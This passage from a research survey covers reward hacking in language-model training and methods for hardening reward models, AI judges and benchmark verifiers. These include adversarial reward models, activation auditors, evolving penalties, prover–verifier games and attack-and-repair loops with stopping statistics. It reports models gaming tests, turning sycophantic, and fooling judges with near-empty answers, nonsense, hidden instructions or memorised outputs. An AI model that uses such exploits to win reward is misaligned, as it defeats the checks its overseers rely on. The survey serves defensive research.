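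Suppose *T* is 0, *λ* is 10 and *C* is 25. If the model under attack and the second model both score an answer at 1, the attacker's reward is 1 − 10 = −9. If the second model scores it at −2 instead, the reward is 1 + 20 = 21. If the model under attack scores an answer at −0.5, the reward is −0.5 − 25 = −25.5. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that get high scores only from the model under attack.

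The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train the attacker by reinforcement learning on this reward.
2. Keep the answers that score above the threshold and on which the two models disagree far more than usual (by at least 1.96 standard deviations).
3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer that scores above average, and label the ordinary answer as preferred.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.
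5. Attack the new model and repeat. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the attack on three leading reward models. An attack counted as successful if the reward model scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but a separate judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
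|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper claims success rates of over 80%, which roughly matches the human ratings but not all of the AI ones. People rated only 50 pairs per method. The researchers think AI judges understate the success rate because the same answers may also fool the judges, and the 24% figure could be one such underestimate. The exploits differed between models. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

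Chat models trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. In a simulation that used a larger reward model in place of human judgment, the best result improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that performance declined later. The process used three times as much compute as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacks resembled one another.

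Adv-RM misses bad answers that both reward models overrate, even with more rounds, because the attacker gets no reward for finding them. The two models in the simulated tests differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many mistakes.

Later work supports the general approach but confirms the blind spot. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training. Models trained on the resulting reward models drifted less from their starting point, and an AI judge preferred their answers. The criticism came from a study that used Adv-RM as a baseline.

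### Watching for exploits during training

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and trained a second network, the auditor, to detect exploits of it. The auditor takes as input the reward model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes when scoring an answer. An attacker learns to write answers that score highly and evade the auditor. Meanwhile, the auditor trains on the attacker's latest answers as examples of exploits and on answers that people preferred as examples of genuine quality.

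When the real training begins, the auditor estimates the probability *A* that each answer is genuine, and the reward becomes

*R*<sub>gated</sub> = *R* × *A*<sup>*γ*</sup>,

where *γ* controls how severe the reduction is. With *γ* = 2, an answer rated 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one rated 0.2 keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues compared this with retraining. They tested two kinds of misbehaviour: sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

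| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the new attacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Both forms of retraining helped, but neither came close to undoing the damage. Beigi and colleagues blame Adv-RM's weaker result on the biases that its two reward models share. They also call a retrained reward model a one-time fix that a model in training can eventually get around. Their own auditor is frozen during training too, so it can't adapt to new exploits. Its advantage probably comes from information in the activations that is lost in the final score. Even with the auditor, test gaming ended at almost five times its starting rate,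 and auditors trained on other kinds of misbehaviour did little better than chance at detecting it.

A method called Dynalize changes its defences as training proceeds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models for clinical counselling and creative writing. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for habits that seem to earn higher scores from the reward model. It can write one new penalty each time, and a smaller judge then subtracts 0.5 from the reward of any answer that shows the habit. Penalties that no longer apply are removed.

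Without the penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to include the word "galactic". The reward kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks fell. The penalties raised the final score from 3.37 to 3.80 on a counselling benchmark and from 54.8 to 60.5 on a writing benchmark. The common habits became rarer but did not disappear, so their penalties stayed on the list, which tended to grow. The large model wrote 20 penalties over the counselling run, and some soon dropped off the list.

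### Prover–verifier games

The methods above use the attacker to repair the verifier. A prover–verifier game also trains a model to give honest answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) alternated between three kinds of training. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, a "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The next verifier trains on solutions from both provers.

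During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People checking solutions under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the game also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

Training the verifier with this method requires knowing which solutions are correct. Bukharin and colleagues point out that this limits the method to tasks such as school maths, where a rule can check the answer. In such tasks, the trained verifier is mainly useful for checking the reasoning, or for helping people check it.

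Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can also make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. The game rewards the second model for staying faithful to the original solution, including its mistakes.

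### Does retraining remove a weakness or move it?

Some evidence suggests that retraining removes weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues' judge rejected empty responses that it had never seen in training, so it had learned more than the specific examples it was trained on. Adv-RM's attacker stopped succeeding after two rounds. But these tests used the same kind of attack that had guided the repair, and a model trained against the judge or reward model could use other kinds.

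Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model to penalize the habits that Dynalize had discovered, but models trained on the new reward model still learned to hack it.

Huang and colleagues found that retraining can make a judge easier to exploit. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on graded answers, which improved its accuracy on a fixed test set. When they used it in RLVR, its rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's grades for the same answers fell, because the model being trained had learned to submit single symbols or long strings of nonsense. The table shows how often several kinds of attack fooled the judge before and after fine-tuning.

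| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading opening line | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Hidden instruction | 5.3% | 16.1% |
| Near-empty answer | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Nonsense text | 20.8% | 10.6% |

Nonsense fooled the judge half as often after fine-tuning, but the model in training still found a version that worked. Reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to reinforce, so halving an exploit's success rate may only delay its discovery. The original judge was also easy to fool, but Huang and colleagues saw no hacking when they trained with it. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the judge's flaws. If so, a stronger model might find them.

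A more accurate judge can also make the problem harder for researchers to detect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained against judges that reason before answering learned to write responses that also fooled the "gold" judge, the stronger model meant to provide the true score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly warns that when a model and its judge adapt to each other, they can settle on errors that neither corrects.

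Retraining therefore seems to remove the exploits in the new data and similar ones, but leaves others for the model in training to find. Retraining is still useful because a reward model that lasts two or three times as long may last through the planned training run. But a developer can't assume that retraining fixes a judge the way correcting a line of code fixes a bug.

The form of a judge's output may matter as much as its training data. xVerify, a fine-tuned judge that gives a verdict without written reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of the attacks in the main categories that Huang and colleagues report. When they used the larger version of xVerify to train a model, xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a judge more vulnerable because an attacker can steer it. Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge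 also answers only yes or no.

### Letting executable checks decide what they can

Rule-based checkers for maths make the opposite kind of mistake. In Huang and colleagues' tests, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because the format was unexpected. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

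Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of verifier. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a small AI judge then regraded only the answers the checker had rejected. A model trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, against 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong AI judge matters most when answers are hard to check by rule.

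This arrangement protects honest answers from wrongful rejection but leaves the reward open to exploits. The AI judge is the weaker verifier and can overturn any rejection by the rules, so an exploit that fails the rules can still earn reward by fooling the judge. The run in which a model learned to submit symbols and nonsense used this kind of hybrid.

A safer design gives the AI judge less to decide. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), some rubric items have a definite target, such as a number or a formula. For those items, the judge only finds the relevant part of the answer and passes it to a fixed program, which awards the credit. If the target is 4/6 and the answer is 2/3, the program works out that they are equal. The judge can still copy out the wrong text, but it can't give an answer points for sounding confident.

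In the sales task, a program can check the twelve totals, and an AI judge can grade the note. If the totals are wrong, the agent should score zero, however the judge grades the note. An agent that exploited the judge could then gain only the marks for the note, and only after fixing the program. If a judge has to help with a check that code could perform, its verdict should lead to a test that is actually run. The repair tests show why, since a judge approved them and running them showed they were faulty.

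Counselling and fiction contain few facts that a program can check. A program could still reject an empty reply or count how many stories use the same word, but most of the reward would have to come from a model. Baldo and colleagues' results suggest that developers would need to keep looking for new exploits throughout training.

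## Stopping rules and attempt limits

A developer ends an attack-and-repair loop when the attacker has failed several times in a row or the budget runs out. Neither proves that the verifier is sound, so the value of the result depends on the limits the developer chose.

### The limits in two published loops

The table compares the loop published in June 2026 with the one published in October.

| Limit | Zhong and colleagues, June | Zeng and colleagues, October | What it prevents |
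|---|---|---|---|
| Precheck | Up to 4 solver attempts on the original task | A solver attempts the converted task with the reference solution as a hint | Hardening a task the solver can't do, where its failures would reveal nothing about a repair |
| Rounds | 10, not counting rounds that only import shared repairs | 15 | An endless search |
| Attacks per round | Up to 3 | Up to 3 | Stopping after one unlucky attack |
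| Repair attempts | 1 per round; after a failure, the fixer tries again in the next round | A first attempt and a fixed number of retries within the round | Dropping an exploit after one bad repair, or working on it forever |
| Verdicts of "honest work" | 3 in a row end the loop | Repeated verdicts can end the loop | Attacking again and again when the attacker only ever solves the task |
| Consecutive imports of shared repairs | 1 | No import rounds | A task copying repairs without testing its own verifier |
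| Rounds in which the attacker reads the source code | The first 8 | All | In June, finishing without a test under realistic conditions |
| Reward that counts as a successful attack | Full reward on terminal tasks, a tenfold speedup on KernelBench | The same | Treating a small measurement error as an exploit |
| Time | Twice the usual limit for the attacker and solver, ten times for the fixer | Two to ten times the usual limit | One agent holding up the loop |

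The June run on KernelBench also had an overall time limit of about 24 hours.

Both loops call a task "robust" if it survives a full round of attacks, but in the June loop the label can mean several things. The attacker may have failed three times, either while able to read the verifier or, in the last two rounds, without that access. Or the fixer may have decided three times in a row that the attacker had solved the task legitimately. If the fixer was wrong, the task is labeled robust even though it can still be exploited. Zeng and colleagues give tasks that end with this decision by the fixer a separate status, "legitimate".

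The reward threshold matters too. On KernelBench, a loop can call a task robust even though the attacker can fake a ninefold speedup.

### Extra conditions for calling a task robust

The October loop can stop after three failed attacks only if it has accepted at least one repair and no earlier attack on the current version has reached the target reward.

The condition on earlier attacks covers exploits that the judge misses. In the sales example, an attacker submits a program that prints memorised totals, and the judge mistakes it for honest work, so the loop leaves the verifier unrepaired. If the next three attacks fail, the verifier would count as robust under a simpler rule, even though it had just rewarded an exploit. Zeng and colleagues therefore count every attack that earned the reward, including those the judge labelled honest.

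They don't explain why they require an accepted repair. But they ran the comparison on tasks they already knew to be hackable, where three failures in the first round are more likely to mean a poor search than a sound verifier.

Oddly, a task with a sound verifier can never earn the "robust" label. Its loop runs for all 15 rounds, with up to 45 failed attacks, which is much better evidence than the three failed attacks that earn other tasks the label.

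### What "no exploit found" proves

Suppose each attack on a verifier succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then *n* attacks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If the true success rate were higher than this, *n* failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

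| Failed attacks, with no successes | 1 | 3 | 10 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound on the success rate | 95% | 63% | 26% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

If *n* independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attacker's success rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about ten. Three failed attacks are compatible with a verifier that the same attacker could beat more than half the time.

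In one of the main results of the October study, Claude Opus 5 could hack 295 tasks across the three benchmarks with blind attacks before hardening. After hardening, it failed all three blind attempts on 201 of them (68.1%). For each of those tasks, the upper bound on its success rate per attempt is still 63%. If Opus 5 could hack a task in one attempt out of five, it would fail three attempts in a row 51% of the time, so it can probably still hack some of the 201.

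Most of the 201 tasks that Opus 5 failed to hack in three attempts are probably hard for it to hack, but three attempts aren't enough to identify which ones. On the Terminal-Bench and SETA tasks that it did hack after hardening, it succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts. A task that easy to hack would survive three attempts less than 4% of the time.

Adding up attempts across tasks is fair when the choice of tasks doesn't depend on the results. The 603 failed attempts on these tasks shouldn't be added up to report a bound of 0.5%, because the tasks were grouped together only because the attacks on them failed. Opus 5's blind attacks failed on all 53 hardened KernelBench tasks, for a total of 159 attempts. This puts the upper bound on its average success rate across those tasks at 1.9%, though one task could still be much easier to hack than the average.

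A bound also applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. When Opus 5 could read the verifier, it hacked 47 of the same 53 tasks. A stronger model can also succeed where the loop's attacker failed. In one of the June experiments, a loop with a blind attacker and no shared repairs classified KernelBench's matrix task as robust at round 2. Claude Opus 4.7's blind attacks on the resulting verifier succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before any hardening.

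### When attempts are not independent

The formula works best for held-out tests, where each attempt uses a fresh agent with no knowledge of the other attempts. Inside both loops, the attacker reads about its earlier failures in the same round, which can help it avoid dead ends but can also keep it focused on the same part of the verifier. In the extreme case, three attempts always succeed or fail together, so they count as only one attempt and the bound is 95%.

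A loop that stops after three failed attacks in a row also has many chances to stop by luck. If an attacker beats the verifier in 63% of attempts, and each repair closes one exploit without changing that rate, three straight failures have a 5% chance of happening in any one round but about a 50% chance of happening at least once in 14 rounds. A developer can avoid this problem by running a separate test after the loop ends, with fresh agents and a number of attacks fixed in advance.

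Repeating the whole test also helps, because each of Rajan's three runs on SWE-bench Verified missed some tasks that the same model hacked in another run.

Engineers who fuzz software face a similar problem. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail, and the engineers have to decide how long it should run without a failure before they stop. They can estimate the remaining risk with a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see. The chance that the next attempt reveals something new is roughly the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts. If 60 attacks on a fixed verifier included three approaches that appeared only once, the chance of a new approach on the next attack would be about 3/60, or 5%.

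Unlike the upper bound, this estimate uses information from failed attacks. If every undiscovered exploit requires a new approach, the chance of finding a new exploit is no higher than the chance of trying a new approach. However, someone would have to sort the attacks by approach. The count also has to restart after each repair, because the repair changes the verifier.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Marcel Böhme and colleagues, 2021) warns that simple estimates of this kind are too low for fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs. Such a fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular bug as it learns, and the same could be true of an attacker that reads about its own failures. Neither hardening loop uses this kind of estimate to decide when to stop.

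### When more rounds stop helping

Zeng and colleagues saved the verifiers for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks at several points in the loop and had Opus 5 attack each version. The table shows the results as a share of trials.

| Round | Verifier-aware attacks succeed | Blind attacks succeed | Hinted attacks succeed | Honest runs pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separation only) | 96.1% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 94.4% |
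| 2 | 76.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 91.5% |
| 15 | 63.1% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 91.2% |

The success rate of verifier-aware attacks fell by almost 10 points a round in the first two rounds, then by about one point a round. It was still falling at round 15, so there were still useful repairs to make. The success rate of blind attacks barely changed after round 5.

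The number of rounds to run therefore depends on how developers will use the tasks. Five rounds bring most of the benefit for an evaluation in which agents never see the verifier or get feedback from it. Later rounds are more valuable for training, because the model has many chances to learn how the verifier behaves.

It is unclear whether the last five rounds helped. Opus 5, when given access to the verifier, hacked 76 tasks at least once before those rounds and 73 after them, a drop small enough that it could be chance.

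A curve can also flatten because the loop's attacker can't find the exploits that remain. When the attacker could not read the verifier, Opus 5's blind success rate was 24.2% at round 5 and 25.8% at round 15, so the ten extra rounds brought no improvement. When the attacker had source access, the rate had already reached 13.1% by round 5. Before concluding that the verifier can't improve further, a developer should try a stronger attacker or give the current one more information.

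The attack success rate can also rise during a run. In the June run on KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind attacks succeeded 2% of the time at round 2, 61% at round 5 and 0% at round 8. Its hinted attacks went from 17% to 41% to 0%. These figures are for the verifiers after the researchers relaxed the two defences that had rejected honest work.

Zhong and colleagues don't explain the rise. The overly strict defences may have replaced more precise ones from earlier rounds, in which case relaxing them would have left a gap. Opus 4.7's blind attacks stayed at 2% in both rounds, so a developer who tested only with that model would have missed the rise.

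The latest version of a verifier is therefore not always the best. A developer can save every accepted version, score the same set of attacks and honest solutions on each, and choose the version that does best on both. Zhong and colleagues tested their KernelBench verifiers this way, using stored submissions. They point out that this is fair for blind attackers, who would have submitted the same work to any version. A verifier-aware attacker would have adapted to each version, so it has to attack each one again. Any success rate the developer publishes should come from attacks that were not used to choose the version.

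### What the rounds cost

The October loop cost an average of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench. These estimates of model providers' charges exclude some calls, including those for judging attacks and reviewing patches, and the cost of the computers that ran the tasks. Zhong and colleagues report that model charges for their June study totaled about $5,000, including the comparison runs and final tests.

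Dropping checks does not always save money. The Terminal-Bench loop cost $0.80 per task without the fresh solver, but $2.08 without any of the three checks on repairs. The loop may have accepted bad repairs that led to more rounds of attack.

Attacks alone are cheap. For the single-repair comparison, Zeng and colleagues made between 15 and 45 attacks per task and spent $0.24 per task in total, including the repair, so an attack cost less than two cents on average. At that price, the 59 attacks needed for a 5% bound would cost less than a dollar per task. Failed attacks may cost more than successful ones because the attacker keeps searching, and a stronger attacker would cost more. Even so, a separate test at the end looks affordable compared with the loop.

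### When the budget runs out

Both loops return the last accepted version when they reach the round limit. That version may still have a known exploit if the fixer failed to write an acceptable repair. The developer then has to decide whether to keep the task.

| State of the task | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| No known exploit works, and honest solutions pass | Keep the last accepted version, and record which attacker failed and how many times |
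| A known exploit still works | Quarantine the task, keeping it out of scores and training until someone repairs it |
| Every effective repair blocks honest work, or the verifier can't observe what it needs to check | Redesign the task or the way it is graded |
| A sound repair would cost more than a new task | Retire the task |

Quarantine matters most in training, where a model can earn the reward from one hackable task again and again.

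Redesign is usually the right response when repairs keep failing for the same reason. Wang and colleagues included the need for a redesign among their loop's stopping conditions.

The largest published example of these decisions is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of SWE-bench Pro that repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89. Most of the repairs were small. In 228 tasks, the main fault was in the grading set-up or the environment, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when only a few counted.

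Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 tasks that two automated audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. Those hours don't cover all 480 changes in the revision. The final set kept 43 of the 200 tasks unchanged, repaired 68 and left out 89.

If the instruction left out something the tests required, the engineers added it. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, then tried to solve the task from the new text, and the edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. If the fault was in the tests, the supporting files or the container image, the engineers quarantined the task. The 89 discards are the 73 quarantined tasks plus 16 repaired tasks that the team later removed.

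This rule prevented anyone from changing a test to match a faulty instruction, but it also led the team to discard 33 tasks whose tests were merely too weak. They repaired only one such task. Some of the discarded tasks could perhaps have stayed. Rajan found 23 hackable tasks in the new version and, for each, produced a test that accepted the reference solution and rejected the exploit. These were different tasks, and his tests might still reject some honest work, but the result suggests that weak tests alone are a poor reason to retire a task.

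Terminal-Bench's maintainers took a different approach and repaired the faulty tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe how AI agents collected evidence and proposed repairs for version 2.1, and the maintainers decided which to accept. The rule for each repair depended on the fault:

- If the instruction and the tests disagreed, the repaired task had to accept any solution that did what the instruction asked.
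- If a task relied on outside software or web pages that had changed, the repair removed that dependence or fixed it to one version.
- If a task had too little time or memory, the repair raised the limit, normally to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the verifier needed.

The agents' flags were not reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding what to do with a task. The workflow flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 repaired in the final release, for a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures may overstate the workflow's accuracy because the agents also helped choose the repairs.

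A decision to keep a task can also become outdated. In 43% of the repaired tasks, something outside the task had changed since release. Developers should therefore rerun the reference solution at regular intervals, and attack the verifier again when a stronger model becomes available or somebody changes shared grading code. They still need to do this after a new release of the benchmark. Rajan found four wrong solutions that Terminal-Bench 2 had accepted, and version 2.1 fixed none of the weaknesses behind them.

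Developers sometimes give up on a whole benchmark. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal about coding ability and encouraged others to switch to SWE-bench Pro.

### Limiting how many verdicts an agent sees

The limits so far apply to the people hardening a verifier. The agent being tested also needs an attempt limit, because even a good verifier becomes less reliable when an agent can keep submitting work until something passes.

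If a verifier accepts each wrong submission with probability *f*, at random, the chance that it accepts at least one of *k* wrong submissions is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *f* = 0.05, that chance is 5% for one submission, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, an agent always solves 50 and never solves the others. The verifier accepts all correct work and 5% of wrong work. With one submission per task, the agent passes about 52 or 53 tasks, and about 5% of its passes are false. With twenty submissions per task, it passes about 82 tasks, and 39% of its passes are false. The extra submissions can't add any correct solutions, so every additional pass is a false acceptance.

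Submitting the same wrong program again usually gives the same result, because most verifiers' errors aren't random. But an agent that changes its work after each rejection is searching for a version the verifier accepts. Detailed feedback makes this easier. If the verifier in the sales task reported which of the twelve totals were wrong, an agent could adjust each month's total separately until it passed, without reading the refunds correctly. A single verdict for the whole file would reveal much less. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol similarly used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

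For an evaluation, the safest limit is one graded submission, with the verdict withheld until the agent has finished. The agent can still run its own tests while it works. If a task requires feedback before then, one set of tests can provide it and a hidden set can decide the final score. A benchmark that counts a task as solved when any of several attempts passes should report the number of attempts, because each one is another chance for a wrong solution to be accepted.

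Training can't use such a strict limit, because the model learns from the verdicts. Suppose a task appears ten times in training and the model makes eight attempts each time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding an exploit, the model has a 55% chance of finding it at least once in those 80 attempts. Training then makes the exploit more likely in later attempts, so its rate soon rises above 1%.

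Developers can use this to choose how many attacks to run before training. To rule out, with 95% confidence, an exploit that appears once in 80 attempts, they need about 240 failed attacks per task. At the October study's prices, that would cost about $4 per task. The calculation only helps if the attacker is at least as good at finding exploits as the model will be by the end of training.

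## How well hardened verifiers hold against stronger agents

Developers usually can't test a verifier with an attacker as capable as the model they are preparing for, because that model doesn't exist yet. Both hardening studies propose running the attack-and-repair loop with a weaker model and using extra information and computing to make up for its lack of skill. The weaker model can read the verifier's source code, try again for many rounds, and sometimes reuse repairs from other tasks.

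Zeng and colleagues call this weak-to-strong hardening, a name taken from research in which weaker models label training data for stronger ones. Researchers test it by hardening a verifier with a weaker model, then freezing the verifier and having stronger models attack it.

### The June results

Zhong and colleagues ran their loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the verifiers with two stronger models.

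| Test | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, hinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, blind attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, blind attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, blind attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, hinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro that pass | 76.1% | 65.2% |

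The zeros on KernelBench are limited evidence because they come from a single verifier, for the matrix task, after the researchers had relaxed two of its defences. The researchers also tested it by replaying stored attacks, which can't adapt to the repaired verifier as an agent in training could.

On Terminal-Bench, the hints described eight exploits that people had devised, and the loop did little to stop them. Zhong and colleagues say that some human exploits need creative leaps that current agents miss, so a loop made of agents is better at blocking attacks devised by other agents than those devised by people.

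On Terminal-Bench, honest passes fell by about a seventh, successful hinted attacks by about a fifth, and successful blind attacks by more than half. Part of the small drop in hinted attacks could therefore come from verifiers rejecting more submissions of every kind, but the drop in blind attacks is too large for that to be the main explanation.

### The October results

Zeng and colleagues tested the idea on 310 tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna ran the loop on tasks from Terminal-Bench and SETA, and GPT-5.6 Terra ran it on tasks from KernelBench. The table shows three stronger models' results before and after hardening, as a share of trials.

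| Benchmark and model | Blind attacks succeed | Hinted attacks succeed | Verifier-aware attacks succeed | Honest runs pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench** (102 tasks) | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 88.2% → 2.3% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 23.2% → 1.0% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |
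| **KernelBench** (53 tasks) | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% → 0.0% | 88.7% → 0.0% | 95.6% → 62.9% | 95.6% → 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 0.0% | 67.9% → 0.0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% → 1.9% | 27.7% → 0.6% | 64.2% → 44.0% | 92.5% → 90.6% |
| **SETA** (155 tasks) | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0% → 20.2% | 93.1% → 1.9% | 80.6% → 66.2% | 94.2% → 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.7% → 15.9% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |
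| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% → 27.5% | 37.8% → 3.2% | 92.9% → 71.8% | 92.5% → 84.5% |

Every attack rate fell, and outside SETA, honest solutions mostly still passed. But these figures include the effect of moving the grader to a separate sandbox, which doesn't depend on a weaker model's skill at finding exploits. On KernelBench, separation alone had already cut the success rate of blind attacks to between zero and 3.1%, so the loop could lower it almost no further.

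The loop's added effect after separation is the fairer test of the weak-to-strong idea. On Terminal-Bench, the loop removed about 60% of the successful blind attacks that remained after separation for each of the three models. On SETA, it removed 57% for Sol, 44% for Opus 5 and 56% for Gemini. It also lowered the success rate of verifier-aware attacks on all three benchmarks, by 11 to 41 percentage points. A weaker model can therefore find and repair weaknesses that stronger models would have exploited.

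It leaves many others open. The next table gives the share of hardened tasks that each model could still hack at least once in three verifier-aware attempts.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | KernelBench | SETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.8% | 90.6% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.6% | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 75.5% | 86.5% |

Every one of these models could still hack most of the tasks when it could see the verifiers' source code. KernelBench's verifiers held up best against attackers who couldn't see the code but were among the worst against those who could, so they seem to depend heavily on attackers not knowing how they work. That defence is fragile for a public benchmark, because a model may have seen the grading code in training.

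Opus 5 had the highest success rate per trial in verifier-aware attacks on all three benchmarks, both before and after hardening. Hardening lowered the rates, but the attacker's skill still mattered, so a future model that is better at attacking could bring them partway back up.

### What the tests leave out

Luna could both solve and hack all 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in the comparison. This selection favours the method because it leaves out tasks where a weaker model finds no exploit but a stronger one would, and a weaker model is least useful on those tasks.

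The gap between the weaker and stronger models was also modest. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro are at most about a generation apart, and Luna and Sol belong to the same generation. Neither study measured how the defences weaken as the gap grows. A developer would need to know this before relying on them against a model two or three generations ahead.

In both studies, the attackers were prompted to hack but not trained to do so. Each of the October attackers had only three separate attempts per task, whereas training rewards a model over many attempts and could produce methods that prompting does not. But most models in training don't try to hack at every attempt, so a prompted attacker may find some exploits sooner.

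GPT-5.6 Sol also judged which attacks counted as hacks, including its own. If it has the same blind spots as a judge and as an attacker, the measured success rates of its attacks could be too low.

Nobody has yet shown that a verifier hardened by a weaker model stays sound while a stronger model trains on it. Zeng and colleagues leave that test to future work. It would involve training one copy of a model on the original tasks and another on the hardened tasks. The study with the train puzzles made the same comparison, but the researchers wrote the repair by hand.

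### Can patching ever finish?

Some of the remaining weaknesses may reflect a problem that no number of rounds of patching can solve. On this view, an agent that hacks its reward is doing what it was trained to do, which is to find whatever the reward function scores most highly. Each patch blocks one way to get that score, but longer tasks and more tools give the agent more ways to try, and each new model is better at finding them. People who patch exploits by hand would eventually fall behind.

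Automating the repairs partly answers this objection, because the defence improves along with the models. But it doesn't supply missing information about what the designer wanted. In the task about capturing network traffic, for example, a better fixer still couldn't determine whether reading the addresses from the source code was a hack or a sensible shortcut. Someone has to decide such cases before a loop can enforce the decision.

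Zhong and colleagues argue instead that if the attacker in the loop and the agent being trained come from the same generation of models, they should find similar exploits because they have learned from similar data. The attacker then needs to find only the exploits the agent is likely to find. Zhong and colleagues suggest using the same class of model for both roles during training, or updating the attacker regularly.

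If this reply is right, Luna's repairs should work especially well against Sol, which comes from the same developer and generation. The October results allow a rough check. On Terminal-Bench, hardening cut the success rate of blind attacks by 82% for Sol, 83% for Opus 5 and 65% for Gemini. For verifier-aware attacks, the reductions were 40%, 36% and 52%, respectively. On SETA, Sol had the largest reduction for blind attacks and the smallest for verifier-aware ones. Luna's repairs show no consistent advantage against Sol, so the results give the reply little support. The check is weak, though, because models from different companies may also share much of their repertoire.

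Even if the agent and the attacker start with the same habits, thousands of rewarded attempts can also teach the agent something the attacker never tried. This is a reason to use recent versions of the agent as attackers and to keep attacking the verifier during the training run.

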